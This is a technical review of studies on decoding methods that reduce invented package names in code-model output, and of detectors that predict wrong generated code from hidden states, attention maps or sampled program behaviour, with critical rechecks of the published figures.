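Zhang and colleagues write that ActLCD reduced errors by up to 6.5% in Python and 5.6% in JavaScript compared with greedy decoding. Neither figure matches their results, whether read as per cent or percentage points. The largest drop in Python was 6.7 points, for Llama. The largest in JavaScript was 9.7 points, or 67%, for Gemma. They also describe ActLCD's rates as consistently the lowest, but GLM-4 invented more JavaScript package names with ActLCD than with greedy decoding.

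ActLCD still beat greedy decoding in 17 of 18 cases. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding on five of the nine models in each language. In Python, most of these losses were tiny, such as 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-Coder, and DoLa's average was slightly better than greedy decoding's. In JavaScript, the losses reached 9.5 points.

These tests measured only whether a package exists, so a method could score well by recommending popular packages that don't fit the task. If ActLCD's network was not trained on package tasks, its success here would be good evidence that a method developed on prose can also work on code.

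### Eight smaller models in four languages

Djire and colleagues ran a broader test, giving their eight small models 4,000 prompts split equally between Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. GPT-4o-mini wrote each prompt from the registry description of a popular package. The models had to reply with only a list of packages, and each experiment ran three times.

The table shows the package hallucination rate, in per cent, averaged over the four languages. "Sampling" means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 1. "Retrieval" adds information about five packages from the registry to the prompt.

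| Model | Sampling | Greedy | DoLa | DoLa when uncertain | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.9 | 51.7 | 87.7 | 71.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 23.0 | 23.0 | 77.5 | 47.6 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.9 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 19.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 17.1 |
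| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.9 | 23.3 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 17.0 |
| Average | 29.7 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 33.8 | 18.1 |

DoLa had the worst average of all the methods, mainly because of the two DeepSeek models. With DoLa, between 83.5% and 91.2% of the packages that DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B recommended did not exist, depending on the language. Without those two models, DoLa averaged 23.1%, still slightly worse than greedy decoding's 21.7%.

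Djire and colleagues call the method in the "DoLa when uncertain" column Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding, the full name of ActLCD. But they replaced ActLCD's trained network with a fixed rule that applies the contrast only when the entropy of the next-token probabilities is at least 1, so the method's poor results are not a failed replication of ActLCD. If entropy is computed with natural logarithms, the rule would not apply the contrast when the probability is split evenly between two tokens (entropy 0.69), but would when it is split evenly among three (1.10).

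Contrastive decoding with a smaller model averaged 29.8%, and self-refinement averaged 25.6%. Nudging, which takes a token from a second model whenever the first has low confidence, averaged 26.5% overall but 17.1% without the DeepSeek models. The settings list the largest model in each family as the helper, so a larger model's knowledge may have improved a small model's results.

Retrieval gave the lowest rate of invented names in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. It may have had an advantage because the prompts came from the same kind of registry descriptions that it searches. In JavaScript, however, the average rate was higher with retrieval (36.1%) than with sampling (23.4%). Djire and colleagues suggest checking the package index and the search settings.

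### Why greedy decoding is the fairer comparison

On Qwen 1.5B in Python, DoLa reduced the rate of invented package names from 35.1% with sampling to 13.2%. Greedy decoding alone reduced it to 14.9%, so contrasting layers accounts for at most 1.7 of the 21.9 percentage points.

Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and unlikely names are often invented. If a model gives one real package a probability of 60% and each of 40 invented ones 1%, and every name is a single token, sampling produces an invented name 40% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the real one. DoLa would too, even if the contrast between layers had no effect, because its plausibility rule sets a cutoff of 6% here and excludes all the invented names.

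Across the 32 combinations, DoLa beat sampling in 19 but greedy decoding in only 10. Three of those 10 wins are on Llama, where the greedy figures look doubtful. For both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the published rates for sampling and greedy decoding are identical to one decimal place in all four languages. Eight such matches are very unlikely with random sampling, so one of the columns may contain an error. Even without these two models, DoLa has a higher average rate of invented names than greedy decoding, at 33.0% compared with 25.3%.

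The comparison with greedy decoding also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the subtraction. Greedy decoding gave the same results in all three runs, but DoLa's results varied slightly, which suggests that DoLa picked some tokens at random. A better control would keep DoLa's plausibility rule, repetition penalty and any randomness, and remove only the subtraction.

Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, which allows a rough check of DoLa against greedy decoding:

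| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Djire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 23.0 → 16.8 | 24.5 → 20.9 |
| Mistral, Python | 19.0 → 15.9 | 14.6 → 10.1 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 11.1 → 17.4 | 24.5 → 22.3 |
| Mistral, JavaScript | 11.0 → 12.7 | 7.6 → 7.0 |

*Package hallucination rates in per cent, with greedy decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.*

DoLa lowered the rate of invented package names in Python by 3 to 6 points in all four tests, though Llama's figure for greedy decoding is in doubt. DoLa therefore probably helps these two models in Python. The two groups disagree about JavaScript.

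### Why DoLa failed on DeepSeek-Coder

One possible cause is the choice of layers. Djire and colleagues chose the premature layer from layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 in every model, while DoLa's designers used held-out questions to choose the range of layers. Zhang and colleagues found that which half of the layers worked better depended on the model, even on the same task. Djire and colleagues say they based their settings on *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), but that study found that the best settings vary with the model and the task.

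Layer position can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, so the four layers are at the same relative depth in each. Compared with greedy decoding, DoLa more than tripled the rate of invented package names on DeepSeek but lowered it on Mistral.

An uninformative early layer should also do little harm. *PruneCD* reports that DoLa's early exits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. A uniform distribution over that model's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76, using natural logarithms, so the early exits' predictions were almost uniform. Subtracting a prediction like that barely changes the final one, which fits DoLa's small effect on Llama. It would not explain the collapse on DeepSeek, which may come from a misleading early layer or some other cause.

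The repetition penalty of 1.2 is another suspect, because a list of packages has to repeat its commas. Greedy decoding ran without this penalty. Suppose the next token after a real package name is a comma with a probability of 70% or a hyphen with 15%, and the early layer is flat over 32,000 tokens. DoLa's scores are then

$$\log(0.70 \times 32{,}000) = 10.0, \qquad \log(0.15 \times 32{,}000) = 8.5$$

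The usual repetition penalty divides a token's score by 1.2 if the score is positive and the token has already appeared. If the list already contains a comma but no hyphen, the comma's score drops to 8.3, below the hyphen's, and the model would then extend the real name into one that may not exist. But Mistral was run with the same penalty and did better with DoLa in all four languages, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the failure.

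Contrasting only at uncertain tokens, with the same layers and penalty, lowered DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate from 77.5% to 47.6%. The contrast itself must therefore have caused much of the damage, perhaps in combination with the penalty.

DeepSeek-Coder also seems easy to disrupt. Contrastive decoding raised the 6.7B model's average rate from 23.0% to 46.6%, and nudging raised it to 50.8%. Neither method uses DoLa's four early layers, and the listed settings for both include no repetition penalty. Not every DeepSeek model has this weakness, since DoLa lowered the rates of both DeepSeek-V2 models, which are newer and have a different architecture, in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Running DeepSeek-Coder with the penalty but no contrast, and with the contrast but no penalty, would separate these explanations.

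### Useful packages and working syntax

A model can avoid inventing packages by recommending fewer of them. To account for this, Djire and colleagues built a reference set for each prompt from the original package and those with the most similar descriptions. They scored each answer against this set with F1, so an empty answer scores 0 even though it contains no invented packages. If a model recommends four packages and two are in a reference set of five, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

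Greedy decoding had the best usefulness score with all five reference sets, so it was the best compromise among the methods scored on both measures. Usefulness was generally low, averaging 15.5 out of 100 when only the original package counted. One reference set gave a higher average of 21.0, but its packages came from code written by the same model, so the score partly measures the model's consistency with its own output. For the DeepSeek models, usefulness was close to zero, except when the 6.7B model used sampling or greedy decoding. The 6.7B model's high rates of invented packages with the other methods therefore probably reflect a general breakdown of its answers.

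Djire and colleagues also asked the models for complete programs. With sampling and greedy decoding, six of the eight models produced almost no syntax errors. The methods that interfere with token choice introduced errors, especially in Rust and JavaScript. The highest error rate was 29%, for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with nudging in Rust. DoLa's programs had almost no "code smells", which are patterns that suggest poor design. But its JavaScript programs also used very few packages, so having fewer code smells doesn't necessarily mean the code was better.

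### Prompts that name a fake package

In another test, the prompt told the model to install and use a package that didn't exist. Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 of these names for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript from the output of other language models, and reused them for Ruby and Rust. Averaged over all models and languages, 75% of the packages named with greedy decoding were invented, compared with 85% with DoLa. Even the best methods, retrieval and self-refinement, averaged 59% and 60%.

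DoLa produced fewer invented package names than greedy decoding in 31 of 32 cases, but its hallucination rate, the share of package names that were invented, was higher in 24 of the 32. With Llama in Rust, greedy decoding produced 1,189 invented names and 1,263 real ones, while DoLa produced 703 invented names and 158 real ones. The rate rose from 48.5% to 81.6% because the number of real names fell proportionally more than the number of invented ones.

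This result is unsurprising, since contrasting layers cannot check whether a package is in a registry. A fake name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, and the late layers may strengthen that prediction just as they strengthen a recalled fact.

### Do the programs pass their tests?

Two earlier studies tested whether programs written with DoLa pass their tests. Both used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python functions to complete, and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Each study tried both the lower and the upper range of layers for DoLa and reported the better result.

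| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 → 15.2 | 17.8 → 18.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 12.8 → 15.9 | 17.2 → 18.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | – | 41.8 → 37.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.5 → 12.8 | 46.2 → 33.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 26.8 → 22.6 | 35.2 → 36.0 |

*Share of problems solved on the first attempt, in per cent, with greedy decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.*

The Llama results come from *A Thorough Examination*. The gain for Llama 2 7B on HumanEval is four problems. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and doesn't contrast layers, solved just as many.

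The other results come from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too*. On HumanEval, Mixtral solved 55 problems with greedy decoding and 21 with DoLa. They attribute DoLa's losses particularly to a failure to stop at the end of an answer, which also occurred with Llama 2 7B Chat in the Llama study.

DoLa's formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose the token that ends the answer has a probability of 50% in the early layer and 60% in the final layer, while a token that starts another function rises from 1% to 10%. DoLa favors the token that starts another function, because its probability grew tenfold while the other's grew by only a fifth, so the model keeps writing. Both studies predate ActLCD, which could in principle avoid this by switching the contrast off at the end of a program.

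## Can hidden states and sampled programs reveal wrong code?

A probe trained on a model's own programs can recognise many of the wrong ones without running them, but it loses much of this ability on a different benchmark. Comparing what several sampled programs do needs no training, but it requires running the code and misses any mistake that all the samples share.

### Judging a whole program

Openia is a small neural network that reads a model's last-layer hidden state at the last generated token and predicts whether the program is correct. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025), Bui, Vu and colleagues tested it on two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, two sizes of Code Llama, and Magicoder-7B. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. DevEval tasks require a function that fits into an existing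 software project. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

Openia's accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79 when it was trained on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested on solutions to the rest. The same kind of network scored 0.64 to 0.75 when its input was the finished code encoded by CodeBERT or CodeT5+, two models that turn code into vectors. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that these encoders do not extract from the code.

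A change of benchmark was harder. Bui and colleagues trained Openia on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, although both consist of short Python functions:

| Model | Same verdict every time | CodeT5+ | LLM-Check | Openia | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
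| Code Llama 13B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

*Accuracy on HumanEval. The "same verdict" column follows from the number of correct and wrong solutions.*

For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, calling every solution correct would have been more accurate than using Openia. This may be partly due to Openia's cut-off for calling a solution correct. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 63% of its MBPP attempts but 79% of its HumanEval attempts, so a cut-off learned on one set fits the other badly even if Openia ranks the solutions well. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would show whether the ranking was bad, but Bui and colleagues measured only accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

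The last column shows results for an OpenAI reasoning model that read the code and judged whether it was correct. The model may have seen HumanEval's published solutions in training. Its lead disappeared on other tests, and on DevEval its F1 was 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for Openia.

The code models judged their own code poorly. Overconfidence, the explanation Bui and colleagues give, doesn't fit every model. Magicoder's accuracy in judging its own HumanEval solutions was 0.27, exactly the share that were wrong, so it must have rejected nearly all of them. Openia's headline threefold improvement in F1 on DevEval is relative to DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B judging itself. Compared with CodeT5+, Openia had the same F1 on that model's code and scored 4 to 8 points higher on code from the other four models.

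Accuracy means little on DevEval because 75% to 88% of the solutions were wrong, depending on the model. Openia's accuracy there, 75% to 86%, is about what a detector would get by rejecting every solution.

Bui and colleagues also sorted 996 wrong solutions by the error they produced when run. The counts match Code Llama 7B on HumanEval. In 825 cases the program ran but returned the wrong result, and Openia's F1 on this group was 0.82. If they computed that score within the group, where every program is wrong and precision is therefore 1, the probe caught about 70% of these programs. On the same assumption, its F1 of 0.75 on correct solutions means it wrongly flagged about 40% of them. Hidden states therefore carry signs of faulty logic in code, at least after training on code, but false alarms are frequent.

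### Letting the probe choose where to look

In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) asked whether Openia was using the right hidden state. They trained probes on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval, using four token positions: the first and last tokens of the whole response and of the code inside it. The last token of the response worked best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, and the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama. For Magicoder, F1 at the last token was 40% higher at the final layer than at the first, while the choice of layer hardly mattered for DeepSeek-Coder.

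Their detector, AutoProbe, learns this choice. It collects hidden states from the four positions at several layers, learns an importance score for each state, and combines the states, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Such mechanisms usually use a softmax to turn the scores into weights. Two states scoring 2 and 0 would then get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the combined vector would consist mostly of the higher-scoring state. A classifier then takes the combined vector as input.

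Vu and colleagues tested AutoProbe on six code models and three properties of a program: whether it compiles, passes its tests, and is secure. They report that it beat Openia by up to 18% on security. They also report that on complex code it beat other approaches by up to 19% on compiling and 111% on passing tests. These are the largest gains reported, and a gain of 111% is only possible over a very weak competitor.

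Of the three properties, test results are the most useful for a probe to predict, because a developer can run a compiler or a static analyser, which inspects code for security flaws without executing it, for the other two. AutoProbe is "model-agnostic" only in its design, since each model still needs its own trained probe.

### Finding the wrong line

A detector that scores a whole program doesn't show the developer where the mistake is. Andriushchenko and colleagues built one that scores each line, using Python functions and repairs to faulty Java functions as data. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, they had 1,022 programs with 6,893 lines. A fifth of the lines were labeled "hallucinated" after comparison with a correct solution.

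The detector starts from the tokens. For each one it takes hidden states from a few layers, the attention weights to the tokens just before it, and the top token probability. It compresses these into a shorter vector and adds another that marks the token's line. A small Transformer then processes the vectors for the prompt and the program together. If $T_t$ is its output for token $t$, a line $s$ with $|s|$ tokens gets the score

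$$U(s) = \sigma\Big(\text{MLP}\Big(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} T_t\Big)\Big)$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $\sigma$ is the same function as in logistic regression.

The table gives PR-AUC, for which guessing scores about the share of hallucinated lines:

| Detector | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Code Llama 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.256 |
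| Perplexity | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.205 |
| Attention score | 0.493 | 0.336 | 0.303 | 0.454 | 0.397 |
| CodeBERT, reading the code | 0.539 | 0.359 | 0.339 | 0.471 | 0.427 |
| SAPLMA-style probe | 0.669 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.735 | 0.638 |
| Transformer, all inputs | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.811 | 0.678 |

*The published average for CodeBERT is 0.472, but its four scores average 0.427.*

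Perplexity did worse than guessing on average, and a Transformer that used only token probabilities scored 0.255, the same as guessing. The labels may partly explain this, since some mark correct, easily predicted lines that follow an omission.

The attention score comes from LLM-Check and needs no training. It sums a quantity over the line's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so it grows with the length of the line. Some of its advantage over guessing could come from line length.

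Hidden states clearly help. The SAPLMA-style probe, a small network that scores each token's hidden state and averages over the line, beat CodeBERT by about 0.2. The Transformer's advantage over that probe is doubtful. Its average lead is 0.04, while the standard deviations of its four scores run from 0.04 to 0.09, and it was slightly behind on the 33B model. On DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B the two had AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.836. On Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, they were level. Retraining on cleaner labels from GPT-5.2 shrank the gap on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B to 0.022, with scores of 0.499 and 0.477. Both scores fell by more than the score expected from guessing did, so the detectors had probably learned some quirks of the original labels, such as harmless differences in variable names.

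The Transformer also costs more. It adds 100 to 300 million parameters and lengthens inference by 10% to 30%.

PR-AUC fell from 0.719 to 0.575 as DeepSeek-Coder grew, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude from this that larger models make subtler errors. But the PR-AUC expected from guessing fell too, because the larger models got fewer lines wrong. The margin over guessing was 0.41, 0.41 and 0.37 for the three sizes, a decline well within the error bars.

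A developer might use the highest line score to decide whether the whole program is wrong. On 205 test programs from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, with a cut-off of 0.5, this rule caught 40 of 86 wrong programs and flagged 36 of 119 correct ones. (These counts come from the paper's published matrix, as its text swaps the numbers of misses and false alarms.) The rule was right for 60% of programs, compared with 58% for calling every program correct. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that 0.5 may not be the best cut-off. They traced many false alarms to multi-line statements and to `if` clauses, which the automatic labels often marked wrongly. Many misses followed prompts that described the task vaguely.

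### From writing code to repairing it

The detector for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B also had to cope with a new kind of task:

| Training data | Tested on writing functions | Tested on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.176 | 0.255 |
| Writing functions | 0.349 | 0.309 |
| Repairs | 0.288 | 0.614 |
| Both | 0.344 | 0.561 |

*PR-AUC.*

A detector trained on written functions did barely better than guessing on repairs, while one trained on repairs scored twice as high. Training on repairs and testing on written functions caused only a small loss, which may not be real because the in-domain score had a standard deviation of 0.11. The written functions were in Python and the repairs in Java, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the language from that of changing the task.

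Training on both tasks avoided the large loss. This helps developers who know which tasks the model will perform, and Andriushchenko and colleagues present the detector only as a tool for familiar tasks. Even with matching training data, the detector scored a modest 0.349 on written functions.

### A syntax tree rebuilt from hidden states

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) also looks for the wrong line, but it uses the program's grammar, which programmers represent as an abstract syntax tree. For `return n + 1`, the tree has a return statement at the top and, below it, an addition that joins `n` and `1`.

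CoHalLo fine-tunes a separate encoder, such as CodeBERT or CodeT5, on labelled programs to tell hallucinated code from correct code. A probe then predicts the program's syntax tree from the encoder's hidden states. If fine-tuning strengthened the features that matter for the classification and weakened the rest, the predicted tree should contain mainly the structures on which the classification depended.

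A probe outputs numbers, so the tree has to become a list of numbers. CoHalLo first adds empty nodes until no node has more than two children. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it then records the level of the lowest node that contains both. Counting the top as level 1, `return n + 1` could give:

| Neighbouring tokens | Lowest node containing both | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `return` and `n` | return statement | 1 |
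| `n` and `+` | addition | 2 |
| `+` and `1` | added empty node | 3 |

The levels 1, 2, 3 are enough to recover the tree's shape. The lowest level marks the split nearest the top, between `return` and the rest, and each part is then split the same way. If the probe predicted 1, 3, 2, the recovered tree would instead join `n` to `+` before adding the `1`. Two other lists record the type of each node and any labels merged into single tokens.

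CoHalLo compares the rebuilt tree with the one a parser extracts from the code, and uses the comparison to give each line a suspicion score. Jia and colleagues describe this step in two ways that don't quite agree. In one, CoHalLo locates the hallucination from the structures that survive in the hidden states, and in the other, from the places where the rebuilt tree differs from the parser's.

The highest-scoring line was hallucinated in 43% of programs, and at least one of the top five was in 74%. On average, a developer would read 5.7 harmless lines before reaching a hallucinated one. If a developer read the lines of all the programs together, from most to least suspicious, the first 1% of the code would contain 5% of the hallucinated lines, five times what random reading would find. But finding 20% of them would require reading 15.5% of the code, not much less than the 20% needed when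 reading at random.

The encoder is an observer model, so CoHalLo also works on code from closed models. If it reads only the program and not the task, as Jia and colleagues' description suggests, it can't detect when bug-free code solves the wrong problem.

### The shape of attention

CodeTD, a method by Voronkova and colleagues, uses attention weights instead of hidden states. It is based on the idea that a model makes mistakes when its attention shifts away from the prompt. CodeTD measures this shift using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect, so it doesn't need a threshold for "strong" attention.

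For one attention head, the method treats every token as a point and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. The prompt tokens start out connected. The method then adds the other links from shortest to longest and records the distance at which each separate piece of the program joins something else. The sum of these distances is MTD₀ (manifold topology divergence).

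Suppose a program has two tokens. The first gives 0.8 of its attention to a prompt token, so its distance from the prompt is 0.2. The second gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.1 to the prompt, so its distances are 0.4 and 0.9. The first token connects to the prompt at 0.2 and the second connects through the first at 0.4, so MTD₀ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the first token gave the prompt only 0.3 of its attention, the two program tokens would connect to each other at 0.4 and to the prompt at 0.7, and MTD₀ would rise to 1.1. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long programs from scoring higher just because they are long. A related measure, MTD₁, tracks loops that run from the prompt through the program and back.

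In principle a high value means weak ties to the prompt, although the paper states the reverse in one passage. CodeTD doesn't need to fix the direction in advance, because it computes six numbers for every head in every layer and trains XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on labelled programs to learn which values are suspicious.

Voronkova and colleagues compared CodeTD with LapEigvals, an earlier detector that also summarises attention maps. They kept all solutions to a problem together, in either the training data or the test data. The table gives AUROC, with LapEigvals on the left of each arrow and CodeTD on the right. BigCodeBench contains more practical tasks that call many library functions.

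| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.806 → 0.825 | 0.793 → 0.814 | 0.853 → 0.837 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.833 → 0.856 | 0.797 → 0.834 | 0.731 → 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.817 → 0.864 | 0.776 → 0.812 | 0.646 → 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.784 → 0.816 | 0.768 → 0.809 | 0.664 → 0.700 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 0.767 → 0.793 | 0.795 → 0.807 | 0.668 → 0.684 |

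The length of the prompt or the program predicted errors poorly, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.62, so length does not explain these results.

Topology added little. Two of the six numbers are averages of how much each token attends to itself. On four of these models, leaving out Code Llama, these averages alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.818 on HumanEval and 0.795 on MBPP, compared with 0.825 and 0.811 for the full set of features.

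Much of the signal may also come from the task rather than the program. The attention among prompt tokens is fixed before the model writes any code, so the prompt's average self-attention is the same for every solution to a task and can only separate hard tasks from easy ones. Yet this average alone had an AUROC of 0.746 on HumanEval in one head of Code Llama 7B, which Voronkova and colleagues picked out afterwards as one of the best.

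Another of their experiments controls for this by ranking the sampled solutions to each problem by CodeTD's score and keeping the top one. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 39% to 57% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 26% to 40% for Code Llama, but only from 72.5% to 74.3% for Magicoder. On MBPP the gains were 3 to 9 points. Solutions to the same problem share a prompt, so CodeTD's score must reflect something about the programs themselves.

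It is less certain whether that something is attention drifting away from the prompt. As evidence that it is, Voronkova and colleagues masked half the tokens in the middle of each prompt, and DeepSeek-Coder's success rate fell from 35% to 20% while its syntax stayed mostly correct. But hiding half the instructions would cause wrong programs regardless of what happened to attention.

Computing the features for every head raised the time per problem from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds. Keeping only the most useful 5% of the features preserved accuracy and would reduce the added time.

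### Does CodeTD transfer?

Voronkova and colleagues say that CodeTD transfers between benchmarks and between models. To test transfer between benchmarks, they trained it on HumanEval and tested it on MBPP, and vice versa. In the table, the number before each arrow is the AUROC when CodeTD was trained and tested on the same benchmark, and the number after it is the AUROC when it was trained on the other benchmark. The "probability" columns show the average log probability of the program's tokens, a score that needs no training.

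| Model | MBPP | MBPP, probability | HumanEval | HumanEval, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.814 → 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.825 → 0.660 | 0.718 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.834 → 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.856 → 0.803 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.812 → 0.699 | 0.627 | 0.864 → 0.724 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.809 → 0.709 | 0.603 | 0.816 → 0.658 | 0.647 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 0.807 → 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.793 → 0.569 | 0.698 |

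CodeTD lost 11 points on average on MBPP and 15 on HumanEval, though it usually still beat other trained detectors under the same conditions. On MBPP it also kept a lead of about 9 points over the probability score. On HumanEval the two averaged 0.683 and 0.681, so training on MBPP gave no meaningful advantage, on average, over using the token probabilities. The claim holds in the weak sense that CodeTD stays above chance.

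The MBPP prompts included a worked example, but the HumanEval prompts did not. Voronkova and colleagues suspect that this difference caused some of the loss, which is plausible because the method relies on attention to the prompt. A developer who changes the prompt format might have the same problem.

In the experiment on transfer between models, one model wrote the code and another read it and supplied the attention maps. Transfer would normally mean that a classifier trained on one model's maps works on another's, but the published results don't show this.

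For each of the four code-writing models tested, attention maps from a different model reading the code gave the best detection of wrong programs. On StarCoder2's HumanEval programs, AUROC rose from 0.825 with StarCoder2's own attention maps to 0.917 with Magicoder's. Magicoder was the best reader for three of the four models and also solved the most problems itself, so a detector may work better when the model reading the code could have solved the task. Size isn't the only factor, because Magicoder was a better reader than the much larger DeepSeek-Coder 33B for those three.

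A strong model can also judge the code directly. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.899 on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's MBPP programs, compared with 0.812 for CodeTD. In its written reasoning, R1 traced the programs step by step on test inputs. Combining its verdict with CodeTD's features, which come from a small model's attention maps, raised the AUROC to 0.932.

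### Grouping programs by what they do

R1 imitates running the program. A developer who can run code can instead sample several programs for the same task and compare their outputs. For prose, semantic entropy needs a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. This comparison is easier for programs, because two programs with the same meaning return the same output for every input.

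Andriushchenko and colleagues cite detectors that judge whole programs, including three from 2025. Arindam Sharma and Cristina David estimate correctness from uncertainty, Chaitanya Ravuri and Saman Amarasinghe use "functional clustering", and Thomas Valentin and colleagues propose "incoherence" as a measure of error that needs no correct output for comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that many such detectors depend on running the code.

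Three invented programs show why behaviour is a better guide than wording. The task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list:

```python
def a(xs): return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
def b(xs): return sorted(xs)[-2]
def c(xs): return max(x for x in xs if x != max(xs))
```

Programs `a` and `b` look almost alike, and an encoder would probably place them close together. Program `c` looks quite different. Their outputs sort them the other way:

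| Input | `a` | `b` | `c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Programs `a` and `c` form one group, and `b`, which does not remove duplicates, forms another. The groups contain 2/3 and 1/3 of the programs, so the semantic entropy is 0.64. A developer could treat that as a warning, or take a program from the larger group, which is correct here.

Disagreement also puts a floor under the error rate. Draw two programs independently and run both on a random input. If each input has only one correct output, the programs can differ only when at least one of them is wrong. With $e$ as the chance that a random program is wrong on a random input,

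$$P(\text{outputs differ}) \le 2e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{outputs differ})$$

In the example, two draws differ on [5, 5, 3] with probability 4/9 and never on [1, 2, 3], so the average probability over the two inputs is 0.22. The error rate must therefore be at least half that, 0.11, and we can calculate this bound without knowing the correct answers. The actual error rate is 0.17, since one program in three fails on one of the two inputs.

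The result depends on the inputs. With only [1, 2, 3], all three programs agree and the entropy is zero. The floor also assumes that the task has one right answer. If a task asks for any route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes and look incoherent. Running unchecked code can also be unsafe.

The floor doesn't account for errors that the samples share. If the model writes `b` every time, the outputs always agree, so the entropy and the floor are both zero even though every program is wrong.

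Hidden states might help when all the programs sampled for a task behave alike, because a probe trained on labelled programs doesn't need the samples to vary. The comparisons by Bui, Andriushchenko, Voronkova and their colleagues don't test this, because none includes a detector that groups programs by behaviour. A useful experiment would use only tasks where all the samples behave alike and check whether a probe can still tell wrong programs from right ones.

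### Detectors from prose, used on code

Those three groups' comparisons also omit EigenScore, which measures how much hidden states vary across sampled answers. It would be a natural candidate for code because it needs no labels and doesn't require running the program. The closest experiment in those comparisons uses InterrogateLLM, a method developed for prose that tries to reconstruct the question from the answer and compares the reconstruction with the original using a text encoder. Voronkova and colleagues adapted it to code, using a code encoder. Its AUROC on MBPP was 0.61 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for CodeTD in the same tests.

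It is hard to predict how well EigenScore would work on code. Programs `a` and `c` should have similar hidden states if the model represents what a program does, and dissimilar ones if it mainly represents the wording.

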